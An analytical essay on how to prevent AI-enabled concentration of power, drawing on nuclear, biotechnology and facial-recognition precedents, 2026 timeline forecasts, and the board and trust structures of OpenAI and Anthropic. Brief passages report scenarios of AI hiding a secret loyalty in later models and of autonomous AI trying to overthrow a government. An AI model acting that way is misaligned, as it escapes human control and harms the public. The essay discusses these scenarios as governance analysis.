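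Historians disagree about whether any agreement was possible. Some blame the terms of the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Soviet leaders rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. On this view, a less rigid negotiator or a different order of steps might have produced an agreement. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any deal that let foreigners into Soviet mines and factories. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* give the doubters some support. They show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

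The papers are not enough to determine what would have happened if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice in 1944, before the bomb existed and before Stalin had ordered a crash programme to match it. By Capoccia and Kelemen's test, 1946 counts as a critical juncture only if a deal was plausible, and the evidence so far leaves that uncertain. If no deal was plausible, even a brilliant diplomat would have had no leverage that year.

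### A second chance in 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was another attempt to set rules for nuclear weapons, with a much smaller aim. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Those five promised not to help others get them, and every other member promised not to acquire them and to accept international inspection. In return, the non-nuclear members received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

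The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 because neither had to give up anything it already had, and both feared a world with dozens of nuclear powers. An agreement in 1946 would have required the United States to give up its lead and the Soviet Union to give up its hope of catching up. The treaty came more than twenty years later, well into an arms race, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that leverage only falls over time.

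Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and nearly every country belongs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built them too. Nine countries now have nuclear arms, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be 15 or 25 by the 1970s. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991, much as Lilienthal's consultants would have predicted.

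For preventing concentrated power, the terms of a treaty matter more than when it is signed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but the countries that had built them first kept theirs, and the promise to disarm had no deadline. A second chance to set AI rules could easily produce a similar agreement, in which the leading companies and governments keep everyone else out.

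### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Molecular biologists set rules for their own technology before almost anyone outside the field had heard of it. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

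In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join the DNA of tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to write guidelines. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause.

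About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match precautions to risk. Low-risk experiments could be done on an ordinary laboratory bench, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, with four levels of physical containment and a list of banned experiments.

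The biologists could act this early partly because few laboratories had the technique and the people who ran them knew one another. Almost all of these laboratories depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce a rule by cutting off money, without waiting for Congress. No company yet had a product to defend. The biologists feared infection, which laboratories already knew how to guard against, and Parson found that regulators handle familiar harms like this well. Many of the biologists also expected legislators to act if they did not. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this work at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and members of Congress introduced several bills over the next two years, though none became law.

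The feared accidents did not happen, and from 1978 the NIH gradually loosened its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. The first rules were probably too strict, but they did little harm because the agency that wrote them could also relax them. A statute passed during the alarm of 1976 would have been much harder to undo. Collingridge similarly recommended keeping decisions made in ignorance easy to reverse.

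The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and did not discuss who would own the results. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up a secret programme to make weapons with the same methods. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the basic technique in 1974, and Genentech, the first large biotechnology company, opened in 1976. The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, while private companies followed them voluntarily. The scientists used their leverage on laboratory safety, where they agreed with one another, and hardly addressed questions about power.

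### Police facial recognition

Police in the United States adopted facial recognition before legislators had written any rules for it. Officers in Tampa scanned the crowd at the 2001 Super Bowl, and the sheriff's office in nearby Pinellas County started building a face-search system that year. Other forces then bought their own systems, often with federal grants that did not require a city council vote. The software searched photographs that governments already held, such as mugshots and driving-licence pictures. Researchers at Georgetown University's law school estimated in 2016 that police facial recognition networks covered about half of American adults, and found no state with a comprehensive law on police use of the technology.

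The danger was foreseeable, and civil liberties groups objected to the Tampa experiment at the time. But they had no single moment of decision to focus on, because hundreds of agencies each made a small choice that looked like buying better office software. This resembles the slow build-up that Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish from a critical juncture.

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Oakland followed that summer, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, in 2020. During the protests over the murder of George Floyd in June 2020, Amazon paused sales of its face-matching software to police, and IBM left the business. Other companies kept selling, including Clearview AI, which offered police a search engine built from billions of pictures taken from websites.

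San Francisco's police had tested facial recognition but did not rely on it when the city's ban passed, and Boston's police said they did not use it. New York's police had used it for years, and the city passed no ban. This fits the idea that dependence makes a practice hard to change. Politics could explain it equally well, since most of the cities that passed bans lean well to the left, and a few cities are too small a sample to distinguish between the two explanations.

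Some of the bans on police use of facial recognition were easy to reverse. New Orleans passed one in December 2020 and weakened it in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's specific permission, but a year later it replaced the ban with a law that allows use under conditions. California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters made it easier for police to try out new surveillance tools.

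Other bans stayed in force, but police worked around them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network, despite the limits the city had kept in 2022. Most of the early bans were still law in 2025, but a city's ban can bind only the city's own employees.

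Late efforts have produced narrower results. Detroit's police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face-recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter. He sued, and under the 2024 settlement Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. The rule is useful, but the department still uses the system.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who had leverage | When it ended | What people foresaw | What lasted |
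|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Congress, under pressure from scientists | August 1946 for the statute; the 1950s for custody | Military control; few expected thousands of bombs on alert | Civilian production, secrecy and oversight by Congress, but not custody |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American and Soviet leaders, if anyone | By early 1947 | A nuclear arms race | No agreement, though the idea of an international authority survived |
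| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States and the Soviet Union, acting together | No clear end; members made it permanent in 1995 | The spread of weapons to many more countries | Near-universal membership and the privileges of five countries |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A small group of biologists and the NIH | Late 1970s, as companies entered the field | Laboratory accidents; the organisers set weapons and ownership aside | The guidelines, in a looser form |
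| Police facial recognition, from 2001 | City councils whose police barely used it | No single date; earlier where police relied on it | Mass surveillance and mistaken identity | Most city bans, with exceptions and workarounds |

Early action produced formal rules in 1946 and 1976, but how long they lasted depended on who could change them. One official could transfer custody of the bomb. The biologists' guidelines were also easy to change, yet they survived, probably because hardly anyone gained much by abolishing them. A restriction on a head of state's AI systems would be more like the custody rule, because the person it restrained could also remove it.

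### Whether the cases are a fair sample

These five cases are a small sample, and not a random one. People remember Asilomar because it went well and the Baruch Plan because the arms race that followed was so dangerous. Nobody keeps a list of technologies for which a few well-placed people could have set a good rule but never thought to try. Capoccia and Kelemen's advice to study near misses helps with failures that left records, such as the UN talks, but not with cases where nobody noticed there was anything to decide.

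The sample also leaves out technologies that governments controlled late but fairly well, such as the polluting industries Parson studied and electronic surveillance, where laws mostly followed scandals. If many technologies are like that, founding moments matter less than these cases suggest.

Hindsight also makes the length of a juncture look more obvious than it was at the time. Historians can date the end of American leverage over the bomb to 1949 because they know when the Soviet test took place. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, so an official who believed him in 1946 had good reason not to hurry. People in the middle of a juncture may be the most likely to misjudge how long it will last.

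### When private firms build the technology

The US government owned atomic energy from the start. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, as Congress had directed, acquired every bomb, plant and laboratory in the programme. Private companies own the most capable AI systems, so a legislature copying the 1946 Act would have to nationalise those companies or regulate them from outside. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) also points out that nuclear energy depends on well-defined techniques and on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Lilienthal's consultants could therefore base their plan on controlling uranium mines. Advanced AI chips are scarce too, but a company can copy a finished model in minutes.

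Some lessons from the bomb still apply to private companies. Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* recounts Ord's conclusion that rivals would stay close behind even a very secretive AI project, leaving its leaders little time for safety work at the end. He therefore rejected proposals to delay that work until just before powerful AI arrives.

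Recombinant DNA is a better match for AI in one respect, because the people who understood the technology also controlled it and wrote the first rules. But they wrote those rules before the technology made money, and a single public funder could punish anyone who broke them. AI companies already have customers, investors and rivals, and no funder has comparable power over all of them.

Facial recognition seems the closest precedent for how AI is likely to reach armies and police forces. Private companies developed it and sold it to one agency after another, in purchases too small to attract public debate. If military AI arrives the same way, campaigners may have no single founding moment to prepare for. They would have to find out about hundreds of separate procurement decisions, each before the agency signed the contract.

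## How much time there may be

Work to prevent AI-enabled power concentration has several deadlines. One opportunity ends when a ministry signs a contract, another when a company sells shares to the public, another when AI takes over the work of research staff, and another when an AI system becomes good enough to help someone seize power. These events will probably come in roughly that order.

### Four deadlines and how to tell that they have passed

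Contracts come first because governments are already signing them. Some signings are public, but governments often keep the terms of military contracts secret, and an army on a two-year contract can bargain again when it expires. Dependence on the supplier is better evidence than a signed contract that it is too late to bargain. For example, the army might renew without considering other suppliers, or an outage at the supplier might halt its work.

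A stock-market listing is the easiest deadline to see. The company publishes a prospectus showing who will hold the votes, and trading starts on an announced day. Until then, the founders and a fairly small number of investors can rearrange the company among themselves. In early November, Anthropic was planning to list later that month, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anyone who wanted to change its structure beforehand had a few weeks at most.

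It is harder to tell when AI has replaced a company's researchers. Job cuts would be a late sign, because the company could keep researchers on the payroll long after it could manage without them. A more useful measure is how much of the research AI does unaided. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent about 11 weeks studying this with Anthropic's internal data. ETV Bharat quotes its finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers did describe early signs of such contributions. So the deadline had apparently not passed at Anthropic by October 2026.

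The ability to help someone seize power may be the hardest dangerous AI capability to notice when it arrives. Tests can show that a model hacks or designs weapons as well as an expert, but seizing power takes a mix of skills that testers rarely examine together. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that he couldn't rule out that AI had already reached a world-changing level without the public knowing, though he thought it unlikely.

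The order could vary. A police force that is slow to adopt AI might sign its first contract after AI companies have stopped needing researchers, and some companies may never go public. But contracts and stock listings depend much more on lawyers, budgets and stock markets than on what AI can do, so even someone who expects powerful AI in thirty years has to deal with them now.

### How outsiders can miss a deadline

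In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months after mid-July, and only because Anthropic had allowed METR's review.

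Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement. If a company promises to act when its AI reaches a certain level, outsiders can't hold it to that promise unless somebody can see whether the AI has reached that level.

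### What forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters are dating different milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concentrated on a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world with no AI. They also forecast when AI would beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

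The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which would at least double the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, responds to the AI Futures Project's new dates with his own.

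| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
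| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's findings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had given a chance of under 4% that the effect would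 be so large by November. Lifland and colleagues then projected the new figures forward in several ways, most of which gave a date for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

These methods agree partly because most of them use data from the same company. Some of the data are also impressions, such as the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. An earlier METR study measured a coding speed-up of only 4% to 20%. As the AI Futures Project explains, METR thought that figure was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. METR also warned that the acceleration at Anthropic might apply only to well-specified tasks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

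Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, did not.

Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project has moved in the right direction but worries that some people now treat 2027 as the expected date instead of one possibility. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is at least as alarmed. He expects much faster progress within a year or two, according to his lectures (Christiano 2026, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also warns that AI systems acting on their own could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. AI that could do this alone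 could presumably do it for a person too.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts months before METR reported, so some may have changed their minds. The survey's median date also excludes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never, which makes it earlier. Even so, the survey is a reason not to plan only for 2027, because it includes experts who expect AGI around the middle of the century.

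### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* that nobody should pick a side in this dispute. Well-informed people disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. Individual experts are also unsure. In the distribution Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years.

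Ord converts Kokotajlo's distribution into American presidential terms. It implied a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would mean ignoring nearly two-thirds of the probability.

The forecasts of November 2026 have superseded these figures. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave at least a 35% chance that the same milestone would arrive before 2028, more than a year before the current term ends. Ord's median was still 2038 in July, but he gave it before METR reported.

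The choice of forecast can reverse a decision. Suppose the campaigner from the earlier worked example is saving her money for contract talks in early 2033, and that if AI of this kind came first, it would arrive too fast for the talks to happen. On Kokotajlo's March figures, the chance that it comes first is 63%, well above the 47% or so at which saving stopped being worthwhile, so she should spend now. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, which would favour saving.

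Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments do far too little of this. He compares a minister who picks the most comfortable date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He suspects people already working on AI risk have the opposite problem, and may be betting on early arrival when they think they are only hedging.

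### What to do if there is little time, or a lot

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as today. Work aimed at them would then be worth most, such as work on a clause in a contract now under negotiation, the voting rights in a company about to list, or a promise that staff can still get from their managers. New legislation may take too long. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes in *The closing window for AI governance* that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. The Act does not cover power concentration, and a new law that did, if begun at the end of 2026 and if it took as long, would pass around the start of 2030.

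By 2035, today's leading companies could have collapsed after an investment bubble burst, China could be ahead in chips, and either party could hold the White House. Restrictions written for one company's products could then be useless. Ord therefore advises people who take long timelines seriously to care less about fitting today's politics and to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge.

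Ord lists work that takes many years to produce results, such as founding a research field, building a movement or rising through a government department. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. For power concentration, the equivalent might be a generation of lawyers and military officers who know how to keep an automated army under more than one person's control.

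The risk that transformative AI arrives too soon reduces the value of such work less than Ord once thought. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord told Wiblin that the time remaining also affects whether Europe should build its own advanced AI. There is no point in trying if only two years remain, but with ten years, a European or international alternative to a dominant American programme could be the most important project of all, and it would leave no single government in control.

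### When a named year passes

Ord also warns against tying a cause to a date. When a forecaster names a year, most people take it as a promise. If the year passes without incident, they dismiss the forecaster and everyone who seemed to agree.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story in which AI starts to improve itself rapidly in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside the story, had suggested reading it as a vision of unusually fast progress, but the press still treated it as a prediction. When the group moved some of its dates later, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called them "backpedaling". In November 2026 they put 2027 in a headline again, so they may face the same reaction in 2028.

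People working on power concentration can reduce this risk by choosing arguments that don't depend on when superhuman AI arrives. An army that answers to one person is dangerous whenever it appears, so a campaigner can press for a contract clause without claiming that superhuman AI is a year away. This makes her case somewhat less urgent, since officials find it easier to postpone a problem that has no date. Pointing to the date of the contract, which she can be sure of, would restore much of the urgency.

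### Whether there is a sharp deadline at all

Power might also concentrate so gradually that there is no final deadline. Hadshar described one such future to Qureshi. Americans still vote, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment in the background. There is no coup, and elections stop mattering without a clear date when it happened.

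AI could also take a long time to change who holds power even after it becomes extremely capable. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but it would lack the experience and relationships needed to run Apple. He thinks the gap between reaching high intelligence and being able to do senior-level work could last from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. During that gap, a would-be ruler could not replace his ministries with AI, so he would still need people who could refuse him. Loyal combat drones would need far less experience, so the gap would protect less against coups than against gradual takeovers.

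Power may stay spread out, because almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including some of today's elites and most AI companies that are not in the lead. Hadshar accepts that if AI tools make it easy for large numbers of people to coordinate, the majority could become more powerful than ever. She isn't confident that this will happen, because people often fail to coordinate even when they share an interest.

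If concentration is gradual, late work keeps more of its value, because there is still something left to defend each year. But some chances to act would still depend on particular dates, such as when contracts are signed or shares are listed, and gradual change is easier to overlook. Hadshar would therefore watch how journalists and the Supreme Court will get and analyse their information in ten or twenty years. She expects them to need AI to keep up with events, and whoever supplies it could influence what they notice.

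## How governance at an AI company becomes hard to change

The managers of an AI company decide whom its systems obey, often before any government has bought those systems. Forethought describes a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want the system to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but management refuses, saying this would hurt productivity. The finished system will then carry out unethical but legal orders, which could include hiding a secret loyalty in the next generation of AI systems. A board could overrule the managers, so it matters who appoints the board, who can change the company's rules, and how soon those arrangements become fixed.

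### Who has to agree to a change

Suppose two founders start an AI company and decide that none of its systems may put the chief executive's orders above the law. They write this into the charter, the legal document that sets out a company's purpose and its shareholders' rights. They own every share at first, so only the two of them need to agree. The table shows roughly who would have to agree to a later change at an American company that grows in the usual way.

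| Part of governance | First day | After several rounds of private funding | After a stock-market listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and share classes | Both founders | The board, a majority of votes, and often the preferred investors voting separately | The board and a majority of votes, which the founders may still hold |
| Board seats | Both founders | Founders, lead investors and anyone else with a right to a seat | Whoever holds the votes for each seat |
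| Investors' consent rights | Nobody | Most of the preferred investors, sometimes one named investor | Usually nobody |
| Staff equity | Nobody | No formal veto, but hundreds of people could leave | No formal veto, but thousands of people could leave |
| Computing supplier | Nobody | No formal veto, but one or two suppliers the company can't replace quickly | No formal veto, but contracts worth years of revenue |

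Most large American start-ups register in Delaware, where the law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter change that would damage its special rights. Investors in start-ups normally buy preferred shares, which carry such rights, so each round of funding can add a group with a veto. These investors often insist on the right to approve other decisions too, such as a sale of the company, and usually put this right in private agreements. According to a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's charter referred to a secret list of decisions that had to be approved either by 61% of the directors or by the director whom the preferred investors had chosen. The charter in force in October 2026 no longer contained that rule.

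Each round of private funding gives more people a formal veto. These consent rights typically end when the company lists, because preferred shares turn into ordinary ones. The number of people with a veto can then fall within weeks as lawyers rewrite the charter for the listing, and whoever drafts the new charter has more freedom than anyone has had for years.

A company doesn't need formal approval from its staff or suppliers to make a decision, but they can make the decision unworkable. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. Anyone proposing a rule that would lower the share price is asking all of them to accept a loss.

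The company's dependence on its computing suppliers grew even faster. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A year later, The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put its commitments to all its suppliers at nearly $900 billion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. The burden is lighter than that figure suggests, because revenue had grown 45% in three months and the payments are spread over years. But a board that wanted to stop training for six months would still have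 to keep paying for the computers or persuade the suppliers to wait.

### Whether founders' choices last

Sociologists use the term "imprinting" for the idea that organisations keep features they acquired when they were founded. They usually trace it to a 1965 essay by Arthur Stinchcombe, who noticed that industries often kept the form typical of the period in which they arose. The best-known test on start-ups is the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton began in the mid-1990s.

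Their team followed nearly 200 technology companies in Silicon Valley. Most had at least ten employees and were no more than ten years old when they entered the study. The researchers asked founders what kind of workplace they had had in mind, in particular why people would stay, how managers would coordinate the work, and whom the company would hire. They sorted the answers into a few models. In one, founders hoped staff would feel like family, and in another they relied on formal procedures. The researchers also asked current chief executives about their models, which showed where a company had changed course.

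Baron, Hannan and Burton reported in *Building the Iron Cage* (1999) that the founders' model helped to predict how many managers and administrators a company employed years later. *Labor Pains* (2001) found that more employees left companies that had changed model, particularly the longest-serving ones, and that the departures hurt later performance. Further work on the same companies found that those that changed model were more likely to fail.

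The companies did not change at random. A company already in trouble is more likely to bring in a new chief executive with different ideas, so some of the damage may have come from that trouble rather than from the change. The study also examined how companies managed people, and it offers little evidence about who held voting control. An AI company with tens of billions of dollars can survive a loss of staff that would have put a start-up with forty employees out of business.

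The finding about long-serving staff probably applies best to AI companies. People who joined because of a founding promise are the most likely to leave when managers drop it, which leaves fewer people to object to the next change. This evidence suggests that abandoning a founding model harms a company, but companies still do it, and OpenAI is the most important example.

### OpenAI's board and its formal power

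OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with no shareholders. Its backers, who included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, pledged $1 billion but gave far less. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and were discussing a for-profit company, which Musk wanted to control. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder, that the proposed terms gave Musk a path to absolute control over the most advanced AI. The talks collapsed, and Musk left the board in early 2018. Objections from two people carried great weight at that stage because no investor, customer or shareholding employee stood to lose from them.

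In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns, limiting the earliest investors to 100 times their money. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and any profit above the caps would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and about $13 billion in all by 2023. It had no seat on the board, but it supplied the computing power. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that nobody had ever judged this the best possible structure. OpenAI's founders chose a non-profit, and every later version was the best they could do without undoing that choice.

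On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Four votes were enough, because the board had shrunk from nine members to six that year after three resigned and the rest did not agree on replacements. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Within days, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and already had the computers they would need. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive if everyone left.

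Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive five days after its board removed him. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him remained on the new board. The law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate later concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. That authority was not enough to make the dismissal last.

The directors made mistakes that another board might have avoided. They gave the staff almost no explanation, and the interim chief executive they appointed soon sided with Altman. Better preparation might have changed the result, though it's impossible to tell from one crisis how much it would have helped. But a board that held the same vote in 2018 would have faced a much smaller staff, and no Microsoft investment or share sale.

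Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while the board members and several researchers most concerned with safety left. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring kept the non-profit, now a foundation, in control of board appointments. Fried doubts this solves the problem, because nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board.

Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement held for two decades, while it cost Unilever little. Then in 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. Unilever overrode them in 2022, gave the partner permanent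 rights and later spun off its ice-cream business. Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies Fried and Reiter know of that have given such guardians power over investors.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In 2023 it added an outside check, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The Trust holds a special share that carries this right but cannot earn money. It does not run the company, and it can remove the chief executive only by replacing directors, who could then dismiss him.

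Under the original arrangement, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow as the technology became more powerful (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). One early threshold was apparently 75% of votes, though the company did not publish the agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that outsiders could not judge the Trust's strength without such details. It also pointed out that the company and its larger long-term stockholders had the right to enforce the agreement, while the trustees apparently did not.

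The Trust appointed software executive Jay Kreps to the board in 2024, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's appointees four of the seven seats for the first time, counting Chris Liddell, a former White House official whom the Trust probably also appointed.

Kreps resigned in May, and according to loops his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors whom the Trust had chosen and three whom it had not, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. The Trust's majority therefore lasted only a few weeks, and the Trust then went months without one because the trustees had not filled a seat they had the right to fill.

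The Trust also had vacancies. In January 2026 it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, but he left in August to become Anthropic's head of global affairs. His departure reduced the Trust to three members, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026), published in The Information. Trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted improperly, but a check works less well if its members can move on to senior jobs under the people they are checking.

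Anthropic changed the balance of power between the Trust and the founders when it listed in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that describes the company to investors, a company owned by the seven founders gets a single new share, although the founders together own only about 10% of the business. That share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic sells to the public. The founders decide by majority how to use it. If they deadlock, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

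The Trust still formally elects most of the board, four of seven seats by NPR's count. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report and so a weaker source, says the fourth appointment also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of the founders, sits on that committee. If the report is right, the founders could limit the Trust to three seats by rejecting its candidates for the fourth.

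Dissolving the Trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR. Investors can no longer remove it against the founders' wishes, and any one founder can block its removal. But if the founders agree to dissolve it, they need fewer allies than a 75% threshold would have required. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a risky model, founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees. The listing therefore made the Trust safer from investors but more dependent on the people it would have to restrain if one of them tried to misuse the company's AI.

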